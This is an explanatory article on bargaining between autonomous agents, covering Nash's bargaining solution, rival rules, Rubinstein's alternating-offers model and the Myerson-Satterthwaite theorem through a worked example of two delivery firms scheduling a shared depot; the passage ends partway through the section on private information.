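# Bargaining between autonomous agents with partly conflicting interests

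## Why agents with partly conflicting interests bargain

Bargaining, or negotiation, is the exchange of offers between parties until they agree on an outcome or give up. People bargain over wages, borders and holiday plans. Since the 1980s, computer scientists have also built programs that bargain, some to assist human negotiators and some to replace them. The field that studies these programs is called automated negotiation. *Learning in automated negotiation* (Renting, 2025) lists traffic-light coordination, calendar scheduling and balancing supply and demand in local power grids among its applications. Typically, a program acts for a principal, the person or organisation whose interests it serves, and bargains with programs that act for others.

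### Mixed motives

Agents have a reason to bargain when their interests partly conflict. In *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) place interactions on a line from pure common interest to pure conflict. Under pure common interest, whatever raises one agent's payoff raises the others' too, so the agents need only find the best plan and carry it out. In pure conflict, such as chess, one side's gain is always the other's loss, so no offer could benefit both. Everything in between is a mixed-motive game, in which the parties share some interests and conflict on others. For example, two firms that use the same depot both lose if their trucks block the gate, but each wants the early slot.

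Many games lie between pure conflict and pure common interest. Pure conflict is rare with more than two players, because a third player usually gives some pair a reason to work together. Even when there are only two players with two actions each, Dafoe and colleagues find some common interest in the overwhelming majority of the 144 games that differ in how the players rank the outcomes. They believe pure conflict is also rare in the situations that people and machines actually meet. This seems plausible, but they don't measure it, and counting possible games doesn't show how often each one occurs.

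Machine learning research had paid more attention to pure conflict than related fields had. When Dafoe and colleagues sorted papers by keyword, a method they call a rough proxy, work on pure conflict drew around 10 to 15% of the multi-agent citations in machine learning and reinforcement learning, against 2% in economics and 4% in other multi-agent research. In response, they proposed a field they named cooperative AI, which is AI research that helps individuals, human or machine, find ways to improve their joint welfare. It studies how agents understand one another, communicate and make commitments, and which institutions support them in this. *Cooperate to Compete* (2026) introduces a test environment of the kind the field has in mind, a game in which language-model agents fight for territory on a map and can negotiate with one another, so an ally can later become an obstacle.

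### The bargaining problem

Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, represented bargaining between two parties as points in a plane. Each party has a utility function, which assigns every outcome a number for how much the party wants it. The utility of a lottery is the average of the utilities of its prizes, weighted by their probabilities. Every possible agreement corresponds to a point (*u*<sub>A</sub>, *u*<sub>B</sub>), and the set *F* of all these points is the feasible set. The disagreement point, *d* = (*d*<sub>A</sub>, *d*<sub>B</sub>), gives the utility each party gets if they reach no agreement.

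Roth (1977), in *Individual Rationality and Nash's Solution to the Bargaining Problem*, requires *F* to be closed, bounded and convex, and to contain at least one point that both parties prefer to *d*. *F* is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. Lotteries guarantee this, because parties who could agree on either of two outcomes could also agree to draw lots between them.

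An agreement is Pareto-efficient if no other feasible agreement makes one party better off without making another worse off. The efficient points form the Pareto frontier, the outer edge of *F*. The surplus is the total gain that an agreement yields over no agreement. A party's reservation value is the lowest payoff it would accept rather than walk away, which in the simplest case equals its payoff at *d*.

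In the example used from here on, the agents of two delivery firms, A and B, must agree on one of six schedules for a depot the firms share. The firms make no payments to each other, but they may agree to draw lots between schedules.

| Outcome | Worth to A | Worth to B | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| S2 | 85 | 85 | 170 |
| S3 | 140 | 70 | 210 |
| S4 | 160 | 63 | 223 |
| S5 | 190 | 35 | 225 |
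| S6 | 200 | 20 | 220 |
| No agreement | 0 | 0 | – |

(The surplus column adds A's figure to B's, which makes sense only if the two firms measure worth in a common unit.)

From S1 to S6, A's figure rises at every step and B's falls, so no schedule is better than another for both firms, and all six are efficient among plain schedules. They remain efficient when lotteries are allowed, because B loses more for each unit A gains with every step. Moving from S1 to S2 lowers B's figure by 15 and raises A's by 85, so B loses about 0.18 units for each unit A gains. In the later steps, B loses 0.27, 0.35, 0.93 and 1.5 units. A lottery over two schedules that gives A the same expected figure as a schedule between them therefore gives B less. For example, if the firms mix S2 and S4 so that A expects 140, its figure under S3, they must pick S4 with probability 11/15. B then expects about 68.9, compared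 with 70 under S3.

Efficiency rules out some options, such as tossing a fair coin between the firms' favourites, S6 and S1. The firms would expect (100, 60) from the toss, and both S3 and S4 are better for both of them. But efficiency alone cannot settle the choice among the six, since S1 is efficient, like S2, even though A gains nothing from it. To choose, the firms need either a principle for selecting among efficient points, which theorists call a bargaining solution, or a process of offers that ends at one of them.

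### Bargaining and its alternatives

Renting points out that norms such as right-of-way rules, or a coordination protocol fixed in advance, already settle many conflicts of interest, and that agents bargain where no such method exists. Bargaining appeals to designers mainly because it needs no central authority. *Automated Configuration and Usage of Strategy Portfolios for Bargaining* (Renting, Hoos and Jonker, 2022) describes it as a prominent decentralised way to solve mixed-motive problems, with examples including warehouse robots and autonomous vehicles.

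Bargaining also lets the parties keep most of their preferences private, although offers still reveal something about them. Nash assumed that each bargainer fully knows the other's preferences, but automated negotiators usually don't. The agent that Renting and colleagues built, for example, has to estimate its opponent's utilities from the opponent's behaviour. At the depot, neither firm has to tell a competitor which customers it serves or what a late delivery costs it.

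Bargaining is most productive when an agreement covers several issues that the parties value differently. Suppose two agents divide two resources. One puts weight 0.8 on the first resource and 0.2 on the second, and the other has the reverse weights. Both get 0.5 if they halve each resource, but 0.8 if each takes all of the one it values more. In Nash's own example, the whole surplus also comes from differences in taste, because Bill and Jack have no money and produce nothing, but can swap belongings. Under Nash's theory, Bill gives up a book, a whip, a ball and a bat for Jack's pen, toy and knife. Bill parts with things worth 8 to him and receives things worth 20, a gain of 12, while Jack parts with things worth 4 to him and receives things worth 9, a gain of 5.

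Other procedures work better than bargaining in some conditions. An arbiter who knew both columns of the depot table could pick a schedule in one step. This is sensible when time is short and both firms trust the arbiter, but the firms would have to report their valuations, which they would be tempted to distort, and would depend on the arbiter staying available and honest. An auction suits a case where many carriers want one dock and can pay for it. It is quick and tends to give the dock to the carrier that values it most, but someone has to take the bids. Voting is better for a large group that will be bound by one decision and cannot wait for everyone's consent. With only two voters, S1 and S6 would tie, and an ordinary ballot doesn't record how strongly each voter prefers an option.

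Tacit coordination, in which the parties adjust to each other's behaviour without exchanging offers, works best for split-second decisions that the parties can make by habit, as when cyclists pass on a crowded path. It fails when one side misreads the other. Dafoe and colleagues cite self-driving cars that performed well among other autonomous vehicles but struggled with human drivers who inched forward at intersections. Bargaining replaces some of that guesswork with explicit proposals, but it takes time and can end in impasse, where the parties fail to agree even though some agreements would have benefited both, as five of the six schedules would have at the depot.

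### What bargaining presupposes

The agents need a communication channel and a shared format for offers, so that "S3" means the same schedule to both. This is easy to arrange when one designer writes the rules and harder when the agents come from different companies.

Agents also need a way to ensure that agreements are kept. Dafoe and colleagues describe a car trying to cross several lanes of busy traffic. Another driver would make room, but only if the car commits to moving on rather than staying in the gap. Without a credible promise, both lose a trade they wanted. At the depot, a firm could sign S3 and then send its trucks at the hours of S6, and a partner who foresees this will not sign. Contracts, monitoring and the prospect of future dealings can all make promises credible.

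The agent must also know what its principal wants. Dafoe and colleagues distinguish "vertical" coordination, between a principal and the agent that serves it, from "horizontal" coordination, between several principals whose preferences all count. Cooperative AI research is mainly about the horizontal kind and takes the agents' basic preferences as given. Researchers can reasonably study the two kinds separately, but a deployed negotiator has to handle both. If A's agent wrongly believes that its firm prefers S2 to S3, it may bargain skilfully for a schedule that leaves the firm 55 worse off.

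### Taking turns, and the parts of a strategy

Two agents usually bargain through a protocol called alternating offers. *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model* (Rubinstein, 1982) gives the best-known analysis of it, in which two players divide a pie. One player proposes a division, and the other either accepts it or rejects it, in which case the bargaining continues. Automated negotiations generally add a deadline. Renting and colleagues set theirs at 60 seconds, after which the session ended with no agreement.

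The protocol does not specify what an agent should propose or when it should accept. *Decoupling negotiating agents to explore the space of negotiation strategies* sets out an architecture that divides a negotiation strategy into a bidding strategy, an acceptance strategy and an opponent model. The bidding strategy chooses the next offer and so determines how fast the agent concedes. The acceptance strategy compares the offer on the table with what the agent might still get. The opponent model estimates the other side's preferences or strategy from its behaviour, and *What to Bid and When to Stop* treats it as optional.

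*MiCRO for Multilateral Negotiations* (Aguilera-Luzon, de Jonge and Larrosa, 2025) describes a strategy called MiCRO (Minimal Concession in Reply to new Offers), which is simple enough to run by hand. The agent ranks all possible agreements from best to worst for itself. On its turn, if it has made no more distinct offers than it has received, it is ready to concede one step and propose the next agreement on its list. Otherwise it repeats an old offer. It accepts an incoming offer that is at least as good for it as the lowest offer it is currently willing to make, and it never goes below its reservation value. Because the strategy requires only a ranking of outcomes, without numerical values, the agent needs to know less about its principal.

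Suppose both depot agents play MiCRO over the six schedules, without lotteries, and A opens. A proposes S6 and B answers S1. A then moves to S5, B to S2, A to S4, and B to S3. A's next concession would have been S3, so A accepts, and the result is (140, 70). If B opens instead, the agents make the same concessions in the other order and B accepts S4, at (160, 63). Each agent therefore does slightly worse when it opens than when it goes second. Neither agent has disclosed any valuations, but each has seen the other's three favourite schedules in order.

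The example also shows why an agent would model its opponent. Suppose A opens and knows that B concedes one step for every new offer it receives. When B proposes S3, A can repeat S4 once. B has then received three distinct offers and made three, so it is ready to concede to S4 and accepts. A gains 20 by knowing how B behaves. But if B expects the same of A and also holds out, both agents repeat their offers until the deadline. How well a strategy does depends on the opponent, which is one reason why researchers have found no strategy that is best in all situations.

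### Designing the rules themselves

Most work on automated negotiation takes the protocol as given and looks for a good strategy. Zlotkin and Rosenschein (1996), in *Mechanisms for Automated Negotiation in State Oriented Domains*, asked how to design the protocol, in the hope that designers from different companies would adopt it as a standard. They thought game theory was better suited to this task than to the study of people, because a program fixes its responses before play begins. They wanted agreements that waste nothing, strategies that no designer gains by abandoning, little computation and communication, no central decision maker, and the same role for every agent. These aims can conflict. When the agents' valuations were private, the stricter of the two mechanisms they compared was more stable but less efficient than the more tolerant one.

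In a state-oriented domain, agents carry out joint plans that move the world from one state to another. Each agent's goal is a set of final states it would accept, and each role in a plan has a cost. Actions have side effects, so agents can obstruct or help one another by accident, and a negotiation protocol has to handle both. In one illustration, a couple own one car. On a weekday, the husband drives to work and leaves his wife without it. At the weekend, she takes the car to a baseball game, which empties the garage where he wants to do carpentry.

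Bargaining can benefit even agents whose goals contradict each other, because they can still cooperate part of the way. Zlotkin and Rosenschein imagine two agents that want the same block in different places but both want a stack of two other blocks reversed. Each values its complete goal at 12 and could achieve it alone at a cost of 10. If they immediately toss a coin to decide whose goal to achieve, each expects ½ × (12 − 10) = 1. If they first reverse the stack together, at a cost of 2 each, and then toss the coin, the winner's remaining work costs only 2, and each expects ½ × (12 − 2) − 2 = 3. (Zlotkin and Rosenschein print 4, mistakenly leaving out the loser's wasted work; their own formula gives 3.)

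Where the goals are compatible, the question is who does the heavier share. Let *w*<sub>1</sub> and *w*<sub>2</sub> be the most that each agent would pay to reach its goal, and let *c*<sub>1</sub> and *c*<sub>2</sub> be the costs of the two roles in a plan that meets both goals. Either agent can play either role at the same cost, and they may draw lots for the roles. Zlotkin and Rosenschein prove that a deal acceptable to both exists exactly when some such plan satisfies

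*w*<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub> ≥ *c*<sub>1</sub> + *c*<sub>2</sub> and min(*w*<sub>1</sub>, *w*<sub>2</sub>) ≥ min(*c*<sub>1</sub>, *c*<sub>2</sub>).

The sum condition means that the agents are together willing to take on all the work. The other condition is necessary because no lottery can reduce an agent's expected burden below that of the lighter role.

In Zlotkin and Rosenschein's worked example, the two roles take 2 and 6 units of work, and the goals are worth 3 to one agent and 6 to the other. This leaves a surplus of 1, which their protocol splits equally because it maximises the product of the two gains. The agent with worth 3 takes the lighter role with probability 7/8, so it expects to do 2.5 units of work and the other agent 5.5. The agents differ only in how much they value their goals, yet the one that values its goal more does more than twice the work. Zlotkin and Rosenschein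 recognised that this rewards an agent for pretending to value its goal less. A's agent at the depot has the same incentive. If it could persuade B that its firm has no use for anything short of S5, B would still do better to accept 35 than to get nothing.

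## What theory says about which agreement to choose

Theorists have tried two ways of choosing among efficient agreements. The axiomatic approach is to list the properties a good agreement should have and find the rule that satisfies them all. The strategic approach is to specify the moves open to each party and work out what outcome rational players would reach. Nash thought each approach could support the other, and economists call the effort to connect them the Nash programme. *Fifty Years of the Nash Program, 1953-2003* (Serrano, 2004) surveys this work.

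### Nash's axioms and the product rule

In symbols, a bargaining solution selects one point, *f*(*F*, *d*), from a feasible set *F* with disagreement point *d*. Nash assumed two highly rational people with equal bargaining skill. Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, states Nash's conditions in their modern form:

- Efficiency: *f*(*F*, *d*) is Pareto-efficient.
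- Symmetry: if *d*<sub>A</sub> = *d*<sub>B</sub>, and (*y*, *x*) is in *F* whenever (*x*, *y*) is, then both parties get the same payoff.
- Scale invariance: replacing *u*<sub>A</sub> with α*u*<sub>A</sub> + β, where α > 0, changes A's selected payoff by the same formula and leaves the agreement itself as it was. The same holds for B.
- Contraction independence: if *F*′ lies inside *F* and still contains *f*(*F*, *d*), then *f*(*F*′, *d*) = *f*(*F*, *d*). Losing options that the parties were not going to choose makes no difference.

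Nash proved that only one rule satisfies all four. Among the points that are at least as good as *d* for both parties, it selects the one that maximises the product of their gains,

(*u*<sub>A</sub> − *d*<sub>A</sub>)(*u*<sub>B</sub> − *d*<sub>B</sub>).

At the depot, where *d* is (0, 0), the product is 7,225 for S2, 9,800 for S3, 10,080 for S4 and 6,650 for S5, so Nash's rule selects S4. In effect, the rule compares percentage changes in the two agents' gains. Moving from S4 to S3 would cut A's gain by 12.5% and raise B's by only 11.1%, while moving from S4 to S5 would raise A's gain by 19% and cut B's by 44%. No lottery between schedules gives a higher product than S4.

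Nash's proof first rescales the utilities, whose units are arbitrary, so that *d* is (0, 0) and the point with the largest product is (1, 1). No feasible point can then have a sum *u*<sub>A</sub> + *u*<sub>B</sub> above 2. If one did, a lottery between that point and (1, 1), with a small enough probability on that point, would have a product above 1, the largest feasible product. The feasible set therefore fits inside a square that is symmetric between the parties and has one side on the line *u*<sub>A</sub> + *u*<sub>B</sub> = 2. If the square were the feasible set, efficiency and symmetry would require the solution to be (1, 1). The real set is smaller but still contains (1, 1), so contraction independence makes (1, 1) the solution there too.

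For the depot, the rescaling divides A's figures by 160 and B's by 63. S4 becomes (1, 1), which sums to 2. The other schedules sum to 1.99 (S3), 1.88 (S2), 1.74 (S5), 1.59 (S1) and 1.57 (S6). In these units, S4 gives the firms equal gains and the largest total. The rescaling doesn't require anyone to judge whether a unit of A's utility matters as much as a unit of B's.

Symmetry is often the first axiom dropped in applications, because real parties differ in bargaining power. The remaining axioms allow a family of weighted rules that maximise (*u*<sub>A</sub> − *d*<sub>A</sub>)<sup>*p*</sup>(*u*<sub>B</sub> − *d*<sub>B</sub>)<sup>1−*p*</sup>, where *p* represents A's power and its value has to come from outside the axioms. At *p* = 0.4, the choice at the depot moves from S4 to S3.

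Nash's utilities also reflect attitudes to risk, and his rule favours the less risk-averse party. Kıbrıs imagines the European Union and a candidate country bargaining over a tariff *t* between 0 and 1, which the candidate wants high and the Union wants low. If the candidate's utility is *t* and the Union's is 1 − *t*, both are indifferent to risk, and the rule selects *t* = 1/2. If the candidate's utility is √*t* instead, it is risk-averse, and the tariff falls to 1/3. An agent can therefore gain by acting less risk-averse than its principal is.

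### Proportional gains, equal gains and the largest total

Contraction independence is the most disputed of the axioms, since an option that nobody chooses may still affect what a party can reasonably claim. Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, derived a different rule from a different set of four axioms. Let *a*<sub>A</sub> and *a*<sub>B</sub> be the most that each party could get from any agreement the other would accept. The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule selects the efficient point at which both parties get the same fraction of their best possible gain:

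(*u*<sub>A</sub> − *d*<sub>A</sub>)/(*a*<sub>A</sub> − *d*<sub>A</sub>) = (*u*<sub>B</sub> − *d*<sub>B</sub>)/(*a*<sub>B</sub> − *d*<sub>B</sub>).

At the depot, the best possible gains are 200 for A and 100 for B. S3 gives each firm 70% of its best, so the rule selects S3.

Kalai and Smorodinsky kept efficiency, symmetry and scale invariance but replaced contraction independence with individual monotonicity. Under this axiom, a party must not lose when the feasible set grows and the other party's best possible payoff stays the same. Nash's rule violates it. Suppose the depot could at first run only S1, S3 and S6. Nash's rule would select S3. If S4 then became possible, it would select S4 instead, and B's payoff would drop from 70 to 63 even though neither firm's best possible payoff had changed. The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule would select S3 both times.

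The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule also has an awkward feature. If the depot withdrew S1, B's best possible gain would fall from 100 to 85, and the rule's choice among the plain schedules would move from S3 to S4. B would then lose 7 because an option that gave A nothing had disappeared. Whether this is a defect depends on whether S1 gave B a legitimate claim, which people dispute.

The egalitarian rule, which Kalai proposed in 1977, selects the highest point at which both parties gain equally: *u*<sub>A</sub> − *d*<sub>A</sub> = *u*<sub>B</sub> − *d*<sub>B</sub>. At the depot this is S2, with 85 each. The rule satisfies strong monotonicity, which means that no party loses when the feasible set grows. But it is not scale invariant, and it can select an agreement even when another would make one party better off and the other no worse off. If the firms could reach (50, 50) or (80, 50) but could not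 raise B above 50, the rule would select (50, 50).

The utilitarian rule maximises the sum *u*<sub>A</sub> + *u*<sub>B</sub>. It selects S5, with a total of 225. The rule is efficient and satisfies contraction independence, but it lacks scale invariance and violates even a weak form of monotonicity. It also does not depend on the disagreement point. If B could earn 50 without any agreement, the rule would still select S5, which gives B 35, so B would reject it. Limiting the rule to agreements that both parties prefer to *d* solves that problem.

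### Utilities without a common scale

If B's designer had doubled all of B's values, so that S1 was worth 200 to B, S2 170 and so on, B would still rank every schedule and every lottery in the same order.

| Rule | Quantity it compares | Original figures | B's figures doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | Product of gains | S4 | S4 |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | Fraction of best possible gain | S3 | S3 |
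| Egalitarian | Gains, made equal | S2 | S3 |
| Utilitarian | Sum of payoffs | S5 | S4 |

The product doubles for every schedule, so S4 still has the largest, and S3 still gives B 70% of its best. But the largest sum is now at S4 (286), and the gains are now equal at S3 (140 each). The change of scale helps B under the utilitarian rule and hurts it under the egalitarian rule. B's agent would therefore have reason to exaggerate its numbers if the firms had agreed to maximise the total, and to understate them if they had agreed on equal gains.

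Separate designers usually write the utility functions of automated agents, so the agents' utilities may not be comparable. Zlotkin and Rosenschein start from agents of this kind, designed without a global notion of utility. They use Pareto efficiency as the main standard and the sum of benefits only to choose among efficient deals, since a self-interested agent wouldn't accept less for the sake of the total. In their examples, both agents measure their work in the same units, so the sum is meaningful. Two agents that each score outcomes from 0 to 1 have no such shared unit, and a designer who adds their scores implicitly assumes one.

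Nash's rule and the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule avoid that assumption, but they also leave out information that people may care about. If S4 would save B from bankruptcy but only be convenient for A, a scale-invariant rule could not take B's greater need into account. Kıbrıs also notes the criticism that all four rules depend only on payoffs, so two negotiations with the same *F* and *d* get the same solution even if the things at stake are very different.

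Letting the parties pay each other removes much of the disagreement between the rules. Nash showed that when they can do this, and value money at a constant rate, they should choose the deal with the largest total and split the profit equally. The depot firms face a hard choice between rules because they make no payments. If they could pay each other, they would run S5 and A would pay B 77.5, leaving each with 112.5. The Kalai-Smorodinsky and egalitarian rules would select the same division, and the utilitarian rule would allow it.

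### Deriving a division from alternating offers

Rubinstein modeled bargaining in rounds and imposed no conditions on the outcome. His players share a pie of size 1 and face no deadline, but they are impatient, so they have a reason to settle. A share received one round later is worth δ times as much as the same share now, where the discount factor δ is between 0 and 1.

A Nash equilibrium, in which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone, rules out almost no agreements in this game. Player 1 could plan to refuse anything below 80% forever, and player 2's best reply would be to give in. But the plan is a bluff, because with a discount factor of δ = 0.9, getting 80% a round later is worth only 72% now, so player 1 should accept an offer of 79%. Rubinstein therefore used subgame-perfect equilibrium, which requires each strategy to remain a best reply after every possible history,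 including those the players' plans would never produce.

Suppose player 1 always proposes to keep *x*, and player 2 always proposes to leave player 1 with *y*. In equilibrium, each proposer offers exactly what the other could get by refusing:

1 − *x* = δ<sub>2</sub>(1 − *y*) and *y* = δ<sub>1</sub>*x*.

Substituting for *y* gives

*x* = (1 − δ<sub>2</sub>)/(1 − δ<sub>1</sub>δ<sub>2</sub>).

The players agree at once. If both discount factors are 0.9, player 1, who moves first, gets 0.526 and player 2 gets 0.474. Patience affects the split much more than moving first does in this example. If δ<sub>1</sub> rises to 0.95 and δ<sub>2</sub> stays at 0.9, player 1 gets 0.69. Player 2, now the less patient player, would get only 0.345 even if it moved first.

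*Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* (Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein, 1989) uses an argument by Shaked and Sutton to show that no other equilibrium exists. Let *m*<sub>1</sub> be the least that player 1 gets in any equilibrium when it makes the first offer, and *M*<sub>2</sub> the most that player 2 gets when player 2 makes the first offer. If player 2 refuses player 1's first offer, it gets at most δ<sub>2</sub>*M*<sub>2</sub>. It therefore accepts anything above that, so *m*<sub>1</sub> ≥ 1 − δ<sub>2</sub>*M*<sub>2</sub>. When player 2 makes the first offer, player 1 can secure δ<sub>1</sub>*m*<sub>1</sub> by refusing, so *M*<sub>2</sub> ≤ 1 − δ<sub>1</sub>*m*<sub>1</sub>. Together, these imply that *m*<sub>1</sub> is at least (1 − δ<sub>2</sub>)/(1 − δ<sub>1</sub>δ<sub>2</sub>). The same reasoning with least and most exchanged shows that player 1 can't get more than this.

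### From alternating offers to Nash's solution

The advantage of making the first offer depends on how much the players stand to lose if it is refused. In *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling*, Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986) analysed two versions of alternating offers, one in which the players are impatient and one in which talks may break down. In both, the unique equilibrium approaches Nash's solution as the impatience or the risk of breakdown becomes negligible.

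In the depot example, suppose the firms may offer lotteries, and every refusal carries a 10% risk that talks collapse and both get nothing. If A makes the first offer, they agree on (161.9, 61.2), and if B does, on (145.7, 68.0). When the risk is 1%, the agreements are (160.1, 62.9) and (158.5, 63.5). As the risk falls, both agreements approach S4, at (160, 63).

Let *u* be the agreement when A opens, *v* the agreement when B opens, and *q* the risk of collapse. Each responder gets what it could expect by refusing, so *v*<sub>A</sub> = (1 − *q*)*u*<sub>A</sub> and *u*<sub>B</sub> = (1 − *q*)*v*<sub>B</sub>. The two agreements therefore have the same product of gains, *u*<sub>A</sub>*u*<sub>B</sub> = *v*<sub>A</sub>*v*<sub>B</sub>, and lie on either side of the point where that product is largest. As *q* falls towards zero, they converge on that point.

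Differences in patience still matter when rounds become very short. If one player discounts the future faster, the result approaches a weighted Nash solution in which the more patient player has more power. With discount factors of 0.95 and 0.9, the patient player's share when opening falls from 0.69 to about 0.67 as the advantage of opening vanishes. The difference in patience is thus a concrete source for the weight *p*, which the axioms left unexplained.

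The model also helps determine the disagreement point. Suppose B could earn 50 at a rival depot. If B would receive the 50 only when an outside event ended the talks, and such events were the main pressure to agree, then *d*<sub>B</sub> = 50, and Nash's rule, applied to the plain schedules, selects S2 instead of S4. If B could instead leave for the rival right after refusing any offer, the 50 would make no difference, because B gets 63 by bargaining and A knows that B won't leave. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein conclude that an outside option matters only if it is better than what the party would get by staying. This conclusion depends on timing, because the game can have several equilibria if a player can leave right after the *other* side refuses, as when someone hangs up the telephone.

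### When theory gives more than one answer

Besides rationality, Rubinstein's unique prediction requires that the players know each other's preferences and that delay reduces their payoffs proportionally, or nearly so. If each round instead subtracts a fixed amount, *c*<sub>1</sub> or *c*<sub>2</sub>, from each player's payoff, player 1 gets the whole pie when *c*<sub>1</sub> is smaller and only *c*<sub>2</sub> when *c*<sub>1</sub> is larger. When the two amounts are equal, there are many equilibria, and some involve delay if the amounts are small. A tiny change in these amounts can therefore move the prediction from one extreme to the other, which is a reason to distrust this version of the model as a guide for design.

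The number of players also matters. Shaked constructed a game in which three players take turns proposing and all must agree. If the common discount factor is at least 1/2, every division of the pie is an equilibrium outcome. Each player can expect the others to reward it for refusing a greedy proposal, and such expectations can support any starting division.

For automated agents, the most relevant assumption is that offers can vary smoothly. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein consider a dollar that the players can split only into whole cents. If both discount factors exceed 0.99, any division can result, because a player loses more by conceding one cent than by waiting a round. The depot firms have the same problem if they cannot use lotteries. Suppose both firms have a discount factor of 0.96, and their agents always propose S2 and refuse anything worse. If A proposed S3 instead, B would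 get 70 by accepting but 0.96 × 85 = 81.6 by waiting for S2, so B would refuse. The same reasoning supports each of the six schedules. Many automated negotiations have a finite list of outcomes and fast rounds, so Rubinstein's formula cannot simply be applied to them.

Changing what players may do between offers can also overturn the result. In *Commitment in Alternating Offers Bargaining* (Miettinen and Perea, 2015), both players can visibly commit to a share before each round, at a small cost that rises with the share. With a long horizon and commitment costs close to zero, the opener gets δ/(1 + δ) and the other player gets 1/(1 + δ). At δ = 0.9, the opener's share falls from 0.526 to 0.474, so going second is better.

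In *Perfect Equilibria in a Negotiation Model*, Busch and Wen (1995) let the players' payoffs before a deal depend on a game they play in the meantime. If the players are patient enough, there can be many equilibria, including wasteful ones with delay. *Striking for a Bargain Between Two Completely Informed Agents* describes one such case, where a union decides each period whether to strike. In some equilibria, the union strikes for several periods before settling, even though both sides are rational and fully informed.

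### The demand game

In the Nash demand game, players don't exchange offers. *Indirect Dynamic Negotiation in the Nash Demand Game* (Guy, Homolová and Gaj, 2022) studies a version in which two players repeatedly split a sum of money. In each round, both players demand a whole-number amount at the same time. If the demands add up to no more than the sum, each player gets what they demanded. Otherwise, both get nothing.

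In a single round, every efficient split is an equilibrium. If the sum is 10 and one player demands 7, the other does best by demanding 3, since 4 would leave both with nothing and 2 would waste a unit. The same is true of 5 and 5, or 9 and 1. A rational player demands whatever the other leaves, but rationality alone doesn't determine which demand to expect. Guy and colleagues object that game theory assumes perfect rationality and common knowledge, and their agents instead learn to predict the opponent from its past demands.

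In 1953 Nash proposed a way to narrow the choice. He supposed that the players are slightly unsure which pairs of demands will fit. A player who asks for a little more gains if the demands still fit, but also raises the risk of losing everything. A player with a larger gain has more to lose, so it is more cautious. As the uncertainty shrinks, every equilibrium that leaves some chance of agreement approaches the point with the largest product of gains. This is a second strategic argument for Nash's solution, but it assumes that both players have the same beliefs about what is feasible.

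Zeuthen's older principle reaches the same point through concessions. Each party divides what it would gain if the other gave in by what it would lose if talks failed, compared with accepting the other's offer. The party with the smaller ratio concedes. Suppose A proposes S4 and B proposes S3. A's ratio is 20/140, or 0.143, and B's is 7/63, or 0.111, so B concedes and the firms settle on S4. If they start from their favourites, S6 and S1, and concede one schedule at a time, the principle also leads them to S4. An agent that follows Zeuthen's principle must know both parties' utilities, which MiCRO doesn't require.

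### Which rule the agents will share

Nash's rule provably follows from his axioms, and Rubinstein's division from his assumptions. But an agent's designer also has to predict which assumptions the other side's designer made. Kıbrıs notes that a bargaining solution can be read as a description of how negotiations end or as advice from an arbitrator. The strategic models support only the descriptive reading. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein say their theory is only peripherally relevant to what makes an agreement just.

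Nash's rule is not the only one with a strategic foundation. In 1984, Moulin designed a game whose equilibrium gives the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. The players first bid for the right to make the opening proposal, and the winning bid sets the probability that a later counter-proposal takes effect. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein doubt that this counts as bargaining in the ordinary sense. Still, a designer who controls the protocol could use such a game to reach the Kalai-Smorodinsky outcome, so the protocol can determine which rule the agreement follows.

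Experiments with people have found influences on bargaining that the basic model leaves out. *An Experimental Test of Rubinstein's Bargaining Model* reports that learning, rationality and fairness all affected the outcome when players had unequal discount factors. The researchers' model fitted the data only when it included a bias towards refusing unequal offers. An agent that relies on Rubinstein's assumptions when bargaining with people may therefore make offers they refuse.

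In Van Damme's 1986 game, which Kıbrıs describes, the parties choose the bargaining rule strategically. Each party announces a rule. If the two rules select different points, the parties remove every agreement that would give either of them more than it claimed, then apply their rules again. Suppose A announces Nash's rule and B announces the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule. A claims 160 at S4 and B claims 70 at S3. After the first cut, Nash's rule still selects S4, because removing other options doesn't change its choice. But B's best possible gain has fallen from 100 to 70, so its claim drops to 66.1, then to 64.4, and approaches the 63 that S4 gives it. For a large class of rules, the only equilibrium is for both parties to announce Nash's rule. But this works only if both agents have already accepted the procedure for removing options, and B has a reason to object to it because it prefers S3.

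## What theory says about why bargaining fails

In Rubinstein's model, two rational players who know each other's preferences agree immediately, but real negotiations often end in impasse. War is the extreme case, since both sides could have agreed to the eventual settlement without fighting. DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, take two explanations from Fearon's 1995 work on war: the sides may have private information that they gain by misrepresenting, or they may be unable to bind themselves to a peaceful deal. Better ways of making commitments would help with the second problem, but they also create a risk that two agents bind themselves to incompatible demands.

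### Private information and the price of honesty

Payments make the depot firms' choice easy when each firm knows the other's valuations, but not when valuations are private. Suppose B owns the early slot at the depot and A may buy it. A wants to understate its valuation of the slot, and B wants to overstate its own.

In 1983 Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that no procedure fully overcomes this problem. Their theorem concerns one buyer, one seller and one indivisible item. Each party knows its own value for the item, but about the other's it knows only how likely each value in a continuous range is. The two values are independent, the ranges overlap, so trade may or may not be worthwhile, and both parties value money at a constant rate. As Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, summarise the result, no procedure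 can then combine four properties:

- Efficiency: the item changes hands whenever the buyer values it more than the seller does.
- Incentive compatibility: each party does best by reporting its true value if the other does so too.
- Individual rationality: neither party expects to lose by taking part, whatever its value.
- Budget balance: the seller receives exactly what the buyer pays, with no outside subsidy.

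The theorem covers alternating offers and every other protocol, even though it assumes incentive compatibility and few negotiations require the parties to report their values. For any equilibrium of any protocol, a designer could build a machine that asks both parties for their values and then plays their equilibrium strategies for them. Neither party would gain by lying to the machine, so it is incentive compatible.

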